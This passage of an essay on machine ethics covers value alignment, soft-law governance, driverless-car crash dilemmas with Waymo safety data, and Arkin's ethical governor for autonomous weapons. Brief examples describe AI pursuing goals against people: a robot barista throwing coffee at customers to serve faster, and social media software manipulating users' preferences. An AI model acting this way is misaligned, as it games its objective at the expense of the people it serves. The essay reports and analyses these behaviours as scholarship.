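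The Hastings Center also had fifty years of experience getting people with conflicting beliefs to work on problems raised by new technologies, and medicine offered working models of oversight. Russell contrasted drug companies, which must show in clinical trials that a product is safe and effective, with software companies, which can release an update to billions of people without any outside check. The comparison is fair but limited, because a trial tests a drug against a stated illness, while someone would first have to decide what counts as a good result for a household robot that does fifty different jobs.

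In law, Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, describe a "pacing problem" in which AI is developing faster and faster while legislation, regulation and judicial review are slowing down. Oversight also falls behind because AI cuts across the responsibilities of many agencies and countries. A home robot with a camera, for instance, might concern a product safety regulator, a privacy regulator and a health ministry, with none in charge of the whole machine.

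They therefore favour soft law, which means standards, codes of conduct and similar commitments that governments do not directly enforce. Soft law can apply across borders, and organisations can write and revise it quickly. Wallach and Marchant would add a coordinating committee, which they compare to an orchestra conductor, to track the separate efforts, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together.

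Soft law has an obvious weakness, which they admit, and much of their paper looks for indirect ways to enforce it:

- In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own public promises, on the ground that it has deceived consumers.
- Courts can treat a recognised private standard as the measure of reasonable care when somebody sues over an injury.
- Insurers can refuse to cover a company that has no programme for managing risk.
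- Governments and large firms can buy only from suppliers that meet a standard.

If a company signed a code under which its delivery robots give way to wheelchairs, and the robots didn't give way, the commission could act even though no law mentions delivery robots. The commission couldn't act on this point against a company that never signed the code, though an injured person might still use the code against that company in court. Marchant thought that soft law could also become regulation over time, and cited a California resolution of September 2018 that supported the Asilomar principles, a list of 23 that AI researchers had drawn up at a meeting in January 2017.

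Wallach and Marchant also mention the legal principle that a person or company is normally responsible and liable for harm caused by a device they deploy. They fear that autonomous systems will undermine this principle, because nobody may have foreseen what the system did. But they argue that if societies insist on it, manufacturers will avoid selling robots whose safety they can't guarantee. The second step of the argument from perception would then fail, because robots that could see well might still stay in controlled settings if nobody could afford the liability.

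They take a similar view of driverless cars. They think dilemmas in which every option kills someone have no right answer, but that a society could reflect on them and give manufacturers guidelines about what is acceptable. People would then make the moral choice in advance and the car would carry it out. The lawyers and bioethicists thus expected robots to face morally difficult situations, but not all of them concluded that the robot itself had to make the moral judgement.

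### Value alignment against machine ethics

The main intellectual dispute at the workshops was about what to put inside the machine. Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values, whether or not the system itself does any moral reasoning. When Russell and others proposed it, few AI researchers knew that machine ethics had already existed for a decade. The AI researchers tended to think that the ethicists made things too complicated, and the ethicists thought the AI researchers were naive.

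Work on value alignment starts from the problem that a machine can pursue a fixed goal in harmful ways. Vallor describes a robot barista that learns ever faster ways to get coffee to customers and ends up throwing it in their faces. Russell traces the problem to the founding idea of AI, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. People have to supply those objectives and will always leave something out, so he proposes that machines pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are.

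His group at Berkeley turned this into a mathematical game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human has preferences and acts roughly in line with them. The machine's only aim is to satisfy those preferences, but it has to work them out from what the human does. A small example shows why such a machine would ask permission. A robot tidying a table finds a pile of letters. It estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 30% chance that she wants them, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Asking her is worth −1, because it interrupts her.

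- Throwing the letters out has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Leaving them has a value of 0.
- Asking, and throwing them out only if she agrees, has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

The robot asks even though nobody gave it a rule about asking. If it were 99% sure that the letters were rubbish, it would throw them out, because that would be worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9. Its deference therefore depends on its uncertainty and on the owner knowing what she wants. If it were confident but wrong, it would throw out letters that weren't rubbish.

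Russell's best argument against putting ethics into the machine compares two people who each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two children. Alice gives by reflex. Bob is moved by Connie's situation and considers giving to the local shelter instead before he gives her the dollar. One might value Bob's way of acting more highly. But Russell says that if Alice and Bob were machines without any experience, how they reached their decisions would have no moral importance as long as the consequences were identical, because we build machines to bring about consequences.

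The argument works for any single act, but a designer also needs to know what the machine will do next time. If Connie were lying unconscious on the pavement, Alice would put a dollar in her hand and Bob would call an ambulance. How a machine reaches its decisions matters as evidence of what it will do in untested situations, which are the ones the expectation was about. This doesn't establish that the machine needs concepts such as duty or justice, because a machine with a good enough model of what people want would also call an ambulance.

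Vallor's best argument for the machine ethicists is that people's present and past preferences don't reliably show what ought to happen. We respect people's freedom even when it endangers them, since otherwise anyone could be locked in a padded room for her own safety. Yet we also require seat belts. No fixed rule settles when safety should outweigh freedom, but people make these trade-offs and can give reasons for them. In her view, a program that copies the behaviour of good people learns the pattern without the reasons behind it. It therefore can't explain its intentions, answer for results, negotiate when values conflict, or learn from its moral mistakes.

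The value alignment researchers replied that they were working on this very problem of machines misreading what people want. They also thought a machine with its own ethics could be dangerous, because it might revise its ethics and move away from ours. That worry is reasonable, but a machine that learns preferences can drift too. Russell himself complained that the software choosing what people see on social media had learned to change its users' preferences to make them easier to predict.

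Russell's own list of unsolved problems gives the machine ethicists some support. A machine that learns from a chess player's blunder shouldn't infer that he wanted to lose, so it needs a theory of human error. Kahneman holds that the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it can disagree about how good it was, and the machine would have to serve one or the other. Russell also asks whether machines should simply ignore preferences that come from sadism or envy, and any answer is a moral judgement. The result is operational morality if the designers decide in advance which preferences count, but if the machine has to decide case by case, value alignment includes the problem that machine ethics set out to solve.

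The two sides also worried about different dangers. Many value alignment researchers thought even a 1% chance of superintelligence justified urgent work, just as a 1% chance of an asteroid strike would. Many machine ethicists thought talk of superintelligence drew money and attention away from risks that already existed. Both sides agreed that policymakers should resist premature automation where safety was at stake. Vallor suggested combining the two approaches by using inverse reinforcement learning to make rule-based systems less brittle and having ethicists help refine the reward functions.

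The terms have since shifted. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes, in a list of dubious arguments about the field, the claim that value alignment divides into control (whether people can embed values in AI) and machine ethics (what those values should be). In that usage, machine ethics is part of value alignment and no longer its rival. The paper also reports that scores on one test of AI systems' moral knowledge correlated at about 82% with their general capabilities, though scores on other machine ethics tests did not follow general capabilities closely. Some moral knowledge may therefore come with general progress in AI, whether or not anyone works on machine ethics, but a system that has this knowledge might not act on it.

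### What the expectation did for those who held it

An expectation can help people raise money, recruit colleagues and agree on what to work on before anyone knows whether it is true. Sociologists have studied this for decades, in work such as *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most for technologies that are not yet on the market, because nobody can point to their practical value and investors have to keep paying. Robots with moral judgement were in that position in 2015.

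Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a common pattern that they call a promise-requirement cycle. Someone makes a vague promise about a possible world. Others turn it into more specific requirements, which justify a protected space, such as a funded project, where people work towards the promise. The results lead to new promises, and over several rounds the gap between promise and practice may close.

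The Hastings project follows this pattern quite closely. The breakthroughs in perception suggested that much more capable machines were coming. The meeting in Puerto Rico turned that expectation into a requirement for research on safety, and the grant gave Wallach's group its protected space. The group then recommended that foundations and governments fund as many approaches to value alignment and moral machines as possible. The Hastings Center's *Policy Recommendations* also lists an international congress on the governance of AI, to meet by November 2019, and a close study of AI in health care.

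Borup and Konrad found that most fields of science and technology rely mainly on positive expectations, but here the funders were responding to a fear. The researchers knew that this was awkward, and they managed expectations deliberately. Wallach and colleagues explain that the phrase "provably beneficial AI" caught on partly because words like "safety" and "control" suggest that AI is risky, which might weaken support for AI research in general.

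Promoters of a technology can raise expectations without lying. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, an article about AI in humanitarian aid, argues that public discussion tends to blur what AI does now with what it could do later, and that this draws more people in. Wallach blurred the two in 2016 when he overstated how well computers could label photographs, although he had spent years warning against hype.

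The workshops seem to have benefited from the expectation. Wallach and colleagues write that the workshops played a "seminal role" in creating a worldwide network on AI safety and ethics, and The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* calls the project the first to tackle the challenge comprehensively. These are the organisers' judgements, and Wallach and colleagues concede elsewhere in the report that nobody could measure the workshops' influence.

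Their figures show that the wider field was growing, whatever the cause. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who attended all three workshops, proposed and helped organise a new conference on AI, ethics and society, which had 62 papers at its first meeting in 2018. John Havens, who attended two, ran an initiative on ethical standards at the engineers' association IEEE that grew to more than 1,000 people and led to 14 working groups. Most of this work was about how people should design and use AI, rather than about machines that make moral judgements.

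People who benefit from a forecast can still be right, and the AI researchers who dismissed superintelligence in 2009 had interests too. But the growth of conferences and grants is poor evidence that robots were about to face moral choices, because it would have looked much the same if people had only believed they were. Borup and Konrad also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which an expectation suddenly stops attracting and coordinating people. The funding that came with it can then disappear too.

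### Was it too early to worry?

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, had attacked this kind of forward-looking ethics in 2007. He mainly criticized writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement. He complained that they begin a sentence with a mere possibility, such as "if people could live indefinitely", and end it by treating that possibility as settled and demanding action, for instance by accusing critics of longevity research of letting people die. He calls this foreshortening the conditional.

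He thinks the habit does practical harm because ethical concern is scarce, and time spent on an implausible future is taken away from technologies that are changing people's lives now. He also thinks people who reason this way skip the useful questions of whether present conditions make the "if" likely and whether anyone can change those conditions. One of his examples is the proposal to make machines criminally responsible.

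His criticism applies to some of the expected robots more than others. Driverless cars were not speculative, since they were already on public roads in 2015. A home robot that weighs its owner's dignity against her safety was much closer to Nordmann's examples. The foreshortened argument would go from "if robots act on their own in homes, they will face moral choices" to "we must build moral judgement into robots". It would skip the question, which liability law raises, of whether anyone should sell such robots at all.

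Wallach and colleagues provide some evidence for his view, apparently without meaning to. They report that the Puerto Rico meeting and the first Hastings workshop gave little or no attention to algorithmic bias and the transparency of algorithms. These were problems with software already in use, for example in decisions about bail and loans. The experts on machines and ethics had been discussing superintelligence instead. The field then changed direction quickly, perhaps because the experts already knew one another, and within two years these problems had become central to it.

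Wallach's answer to the general complaint was that adjusting a technology early is easier than repairing it late. He told Shelton that "a little adjustment early on" leads to a very different destination, but that the windows of opportunity for making one close quickly. His example was autonomous weapons. A country that has not yet bought a weapon can agree to a ban more easily than one whose army depends on it.

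Some invented numbers help to explain the disagreement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that badly designed home robots will one day do $1 billion of harm, and that $10 million of research now would prevent it. The expected saving is $50 million, so the research is worth its cost even though the harm will probably never happen. Nordmann's point about improbable futures doesn't change this calculation. But the research might not work, because nobody yet knows how the robots will be built. If it has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the expected saving falls to $5 million, and the money would be better spent on something else.

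Teams that built moral decision-making into software before and during the rise of deep learning mostly used hand-written logic and decision trees, as Vallor notes, while AI researchers increasingly favoured learning algorithms. Much of that code would be hard to reuse in a robot that runs on a neural network. The distinctions drawn in early machine ethics lasted better, since Vallor could still use the concept of operational morality to describe the machines of 2018. Changes in technology affect the legal work less, because a rule that makes a company pay for the injuries its robots cause applies whatever software they run.

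## What moral choices do driverless cars face?

Wallach and Marchant thought a society could decide in advance what a car should do when every option kills someone. Philosophers and psychologists have written a great deal about such crashes. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but most of the moral choices they make are much smaller, such as how fast to pass a school or how much room to give a cyclist. These choices affect how much risk each person on the road bears.

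### The unavoidable crash

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asks what a car should do if it can only swerve left into an eight-year-old girl, swerve right into an 80-year-old woman, or drive straight on and kill both. Some people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her. But the engineers' association IEEE commits its members to treating people fairly regardless of age, so an engineer who programmed the car to spare the girl for that reason would break her profession's code, though letting the car kill both seems even worse.

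Even a simple rule to minimise harm can be unfair. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, he is more likely to survive. A car following the rule would therefore hit him, and he would be worse off for being careful.

Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that better technology won't make these cases disappear. If a car is waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side, even perfect sensors won't help it escape a lorry whose driver isn't looking. Human drivers get into such situations too, but they react in an instant and under stress, whereas a driverless car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier, with plenty of time to think.

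In Goodall's main example, a driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which means a severe crash for itself alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe crash for both vehicles if it doesn't. Goodall suggests scoring each path X by taking every possible outcome x, multiplying its severity s by its probability P, and adding up the results:

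f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 for each vehicle and a moderate one as 4. Driving off the bridge scores 10 and hitting the bus scores 8. Squeezing past scores 20 times the probability that the bus stays in the wrong lane, so it is the best option only if that probability is below 0.4. Goodall assumes the bus has drifted so far that it is unlikely to return to its lane, so the car should hit it head-on.

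The engineers could instead count people rather than vehicles. If the bus carries 30 people and each suffers as much as the car's single passenger, hitting the bus scores 124, and the car should drive its passenger off the bridge, even though the physics hasn't changed. Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part of the formula and the severity the most morally difficult.

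### What people say they want

A driverless car that might kill its passenger in a crash to save pedestrians could be hard to sell. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) tested this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 US residents, and paid participants 25 cents each to consider such crashes.

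In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. Participants who imagined a family member in the car with them still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers.

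Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like everyone else to ride in the self-sacrificing cars. Governments often deal with such dilemmas by making the better behaviour compulsory, as some do with vaccination. Participants disliked the idea of such a law for cars too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it.

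Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that a law requiring self-sacrifice could cost lives. Suppose that driverless cars would save 10,000 lives a year and that self-sacrifice would save another 20. If the law delayed the cars by one year, self-sacrifice would take about 500 years to save as many lives as the delay had lost.

The participants were saying whether they would buy a product that nobody sold, which is weak evidence of what they would do. The market has also developed differently. Waymo, the largest American operator, runs its cars as taxis, so its passengers don't buy the car or choose its software. People who would never buy a car programmed to sacrifice its passengers may still ride in a taxi without asking whether it is programmed that way.

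Rahwan and others also built a website called the Moral Machine, where visitors judged 13 crashes in a session, choosing which of two outcomes they preferred in each. The outcomes varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018. By then the site had collected nearly 40 million data points, according to LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and younger people over older ones.

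The strength of these preferences differed by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Taiwan, than in the Southern cluster, which was largely Latin American but also included France and some places with French ties. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a stronger one for women and for fit people. All three clusters moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to choose which region's preferences to use.

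It would also have to rely on a sample that anyone could join and that was mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. LaCroix adds that people in countries with easy internet access are overrepresented in the data.

His main objection is that researchers treat the survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. Three of the Moral Machine researchers soon proposed automating ethical decisions by combining people's votes. Comparing a program's choices with those votes shows how well the program predicts opinion, but most people could be wrong about whether physical fitness should affect who lives.

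### Objections to the crash dilemmas

Bonnefon and colleagues concede that their scenarios leave out uncertainty and blame. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made these omissions central to a critique in 2016. They compared a car's crash settings with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The bystander knows exactly what each choice will do, and legal responsibility is not part of the puzzle. A car must act on probabilities, and its maker may have to answer for the result in court. Engineers, managers and regulators can also decide together beforehand how the car should respond, whereas the bystander must decide alone and on the spot.

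Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argued in 2018 that these crashes are too rare to deserve so much attention. He recommended studying ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, accept that choosing whose death to avoid is a difficult problem but think it may not be the most important one. After a society has decided what a machine should do, engineers still have to make sure the machine does it.

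Bonnefon and colleagues answer the point about rarity by arguing that even unlikely events will happen with millions of driverless cars on the road. They also argue that the software needs rules for such events even if they never happen. This second claim is too strong, because a planner that scores every possible path will pick one in a dilemma even if nobody has written a rule for dilemmas. Its choice will depend on weights that engineers set for ordinary driving, which is a good reason to look at ordinary driving more closely.

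### How ordinary driving spreads risk

A car can move risk from one person to another without hitting anyone. The blog Ethics Alarms (2017) reproduces an account of a 2014 Google patent in which a driverless car moves away from a lorry in one neighbouring lane and so closer to a car in the other. This makes the passengers slightly safer and puts the people in the other car at slightly more risk. Google may never have used the method, but human drivers do the same thing every day.

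Suppose a driverless car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car, with only its driver inside, approaches in the opposite lane. The more room the driverless car gives the cyclist, the closer it gets to the oncoming car. The table gives invented figures for the number of people seriously injured in 100 million such manoeuvres.

| Gap to the cyclist | Cyclists | Passengers | Oncoming drivers | Total |
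|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 metre | 50 | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| 1.5 metres | 20 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| 2.0 metres | 12 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| 2.5 metres | 8 | 18 | 26 | 52 |

A car that minimises total harm leaves 1.5 metres, the distance Goodall's formula gives if every serious injury counts the same. This results in 28 serious injuries, 20 of them to cyclists. A car that limits the largest risk to any one person leaves 2 metres. Nobody then faces a risk above 12 in 100 million, but the total rises to 32, so spreading the risk more evenly means four more people are seriously injured.

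People who spend equal time cycling, riding in driverless cars and driving would have good reason to prefer 1.5 metres, since it gives each of them the lowest overall risk. Someone who cycles to work because she can't afford a car doesn't have that reason. She takes the cyclist's risk every day and gains nothing from the car's faster journey.

Lin offers a different principle in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*. He suggests that whoever introduces a new risk to society should bear most of it, so it would be reasonable to put the cyclist's safety above that of the people in the driverless car. If the engineers count injuries to cyclists double, the scores are 48 at 1.5 metres and 44 at 2 metres, and the car moves over to 2 metres. But the oncoming driver didn't introduce the risk either. If injuries to her also count double, the scores are 53 and 56, and the car moves back to 1.5 metres.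 Lin's principle is attractive, but someone still has to decide which road users it protects.

The car could also stay behind the cyclist until the opposite lane is clear. Suppose this reduces the total to 4 serious injuries per 100 million manoeuvres, 24 fewer than with a gap of 1.5 metres, but makes each manoeuvre take 20 seconds longer. The passengers would lose about 63 years between them. Both minimising the total and limiting the largest risk might favour waiting, because neither rule counts time. Engineers who let the car overtake have traded some of the cyclist's safety for other people's time, even if they don't think of it that way.

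No company could measure risks this small on a test track, so engineers have to rely on simulations, traffic law and their own judgement. As a result, the trade-off may never appear in anyone's calculations.

### What Germany's ethics commission permitted and forbade

In June 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the constitutional court, chaired the commission. The rules put human life first, so a car should damage property or hit an animal if that prevents injury to a person.

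The commission strictly forbade choosing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A car could not spare the girl in Lin's example because she is young, even though the Moral Machine's users tended to favour the young. The commission also forbade offsetting one victim against another. It said that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, so a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passengers. It thought that nobody could standardise genuine dilemmas, in which a car must choose between one life and another, or program an answer to them that was beyond ethical question.

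Yet it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. This looks inconsistent with the ban on offsetting victims, because such a program may sometimes steer towards one person instead of two. One way to reconcile the two rules is to consider when people make the choice. A car that chooses between two particular people on the road is trading one for the other. But before the car leaves the factory, nobody knows who its victims will be, and a general policy can lower everyone's risk, including that of the person it eventually harms.

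That defence works only if the policy lowers everyone's risk. In the overtaking example, reducing the gap from 2 metres to 1.5 lowers the total risk but raises the cyclist's from 12 to 20 in 100 million, so a cyclist who never travels by car has no reason to agree to it.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted some of the commission's rules. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering somebody's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The law does not specify how a car should choose between endangering one person and endangering two.

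### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that the official number of rides has barely changed since, although the cars' weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the spring, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* described Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as progressing more slowly. Baidu and other Chinese companies also run large services.

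Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from regulators' data that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. The early dilemmas rarely included empty cars. An empty car could swerve into a wall to spare a pedestrian without killing anyone, which makes the choice much easier.

**Crash rates.** By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. In the company's own comparison, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, to about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86%, and those that injured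 motorcyclists by 82%. If these figures are right, the cars have not protected their passengers by putting people outside at greater risk, though the totals can't show what a car would do in any one crash.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but there are some checks on it. The crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo publishes the reports' identification numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The human figures come from police records. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

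The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The evidence on deaths alone is also weaker. Goodall cites a calculation that driverless cars would need to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's published data cover slightly fewer miles than that, and its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

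The best-known failures of driverless cars didn't involve moral dilemmas. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix describes how its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so better rules about whom to save wouldn't have helped her.

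In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but not when a person is under the car. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise has since lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

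Waymo's recent problems involve rules that hardly anyone disputes. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations around school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents came after the supposed fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

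Construction zones twice led Waymo to stop driving on freeways. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had stopped using freeways in four areas until it could improve its software, a day after it had halted service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into floods. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall to improve how its cars follow hand signals from police officers.

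Waymo's designers knew about school buses and roadworks but still didn't get the cars to handle them reliably. Operational morality is therefore harder to achieve than it sounds. These cases also support Charisi and colleagues' call for more attention to whether machines do what people have already decided is right.

California's newer regulations deal mainly with supervision and accountability. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that police can cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law, and that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that a company may lose its permit if its cars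 stay, and that permit applicants must meet stricter safety criteria. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires more generally that driverless cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

In 2014 Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google X, said that a car that couldn't avoid a crash "would go for the smaller thing", according to Ethics Alarms. Lin pointed out that the smaller thing could be a pushchair or a child. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that its cars would save the people inside. The company then denied that this was its policy and said that neither programmers nor cars were entitled to weigh one life against another. But the choice remains even if a company refuses to weigh lives, because its car will still take one path or another.

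Waymo's account of a real collision is mostly about braking. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the fast braking made the collision much less severe.

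But the comparison starts when the girl appears, and it seems to assume that the human driver would have been driving at 17 miles per hour too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, places the crash in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour one. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 miles per hour, since 17² − 6² is about 15.9². If the Waymo car had kept to 15 for another 40 feet, it probably wouldn't have hit her. It had no passenger to delay, and the lower speed would have added less than two seconds per 100 metres.

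## What moral choices would autonomous weapons face?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Unlike a driverless car, which is supposed to avoid hurting anyone, it is used to hurt people on purpose, so it would have to attack the right people and not do too much damage to everyone else. The laws of war have a rule for each of these requirements, and much of the debate is about whether a machine could follow them.

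### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's status can therefore change within seconds, and it often depends on what the person is trying to do. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe.

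Proportionality applies once the attacker has found a lawful target. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Suppose an officer expects that destroying a bridge will kill four civilians and delay an enemy brigade by two days. Software can help her predict the deaths by estimating how many people will be on the bridge and how likely the blast is to kill each of them. The value of the delay is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether her own reinforcements can arrive in time to use it. More data would improve both estimates, but even with perfect estimates she would have no formula for weighing days of delay against civilian lives.

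An engineer could invent a figure, like the 1,000 in the braking example, and a machine would apply it consistently. But the same two days may be worth nothing a week later if the reinforcements have arrived. Lawyers usually ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have accepted the harm, and reasonable commanders disagree.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist, tried to write these rules into software. With two colleagues and money from the US Army Research Office, he built a prototype of an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. The design is top-down, and it works in five steps:

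1. The governor turns sensor readings and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification has a degree of certainty, and officers set the minimum before the mission.
2. It checks the statements against a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. A single violation blocks the attack.
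3. It checks for an obligation. Even if nothing forbids the attack, the robot may fire only if an active order requires force, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
4. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release position that would do the least harm. If even that position would do too much, it tries a less effective weapon.
5. It lets the attack go ahead or suppresses it. If it suppresses the attack, it reports the reason so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan.

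The limit in step 4 depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot is allowed to cause no collateral damage, and at level 5 it is allowed to cause a lot.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation on a drone armed with four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The drone's controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a way to bomb the convoy that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the convoy's military necessity was rated 2, which permits low collateral damage.

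The governor did what its designers intended in both cases, but it spared the mourners only because of where they were standing. If they had held the funeral in an open field, none of the prohibitions the team listed for the test would have protected them. The law probably wouldn't have either, though some officers would hold their fire at a funeral anyway.

The taxi example shows a different problem. The algorithm stops at the first weapon whose collateral damage is within the limit, so it never considers whether less collateral damage would justify a lower chance of success. In the team's made-up figures, a bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a missile had a 20% chance. If each missile's chance is independent of the others, four missiles have a 59% chance, with a far smaller blast. A commander might accept those lower odds to save the people in the taxi.

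Most of the proportionality judgement lies in setting military necessity at 2. Arkin said in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human being assigns this value. People also decided how much damage each level of necessity allows, using values the team called purely hypothetical. The governor is therefore a detailed form of operational morality. Arkin's team also assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, so the simulation did not address the problem of distinction. The tests show that software can apply a written rule, but not that a robot could tell when the rule applies.

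Arkin told Weng that the governor was meant for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in high-intensity wars between states, not in counter-insurgency. He never intended the prototype for real use. The military version, the best-known design for an ethical weapon, did not use deep learning. Arkin deliberately left machine learning out of it because he feared that a robot would start to generalise about whom it could attack.

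One part of the wider system did adjust its behaviour. If an attack caused more damage than the robot had predicted, a variable Arkin called guilt increased and made the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances. After enough errors, it would stop attacking altogether. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Pentagon planned to use the design, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

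### Would robots break the law less often?

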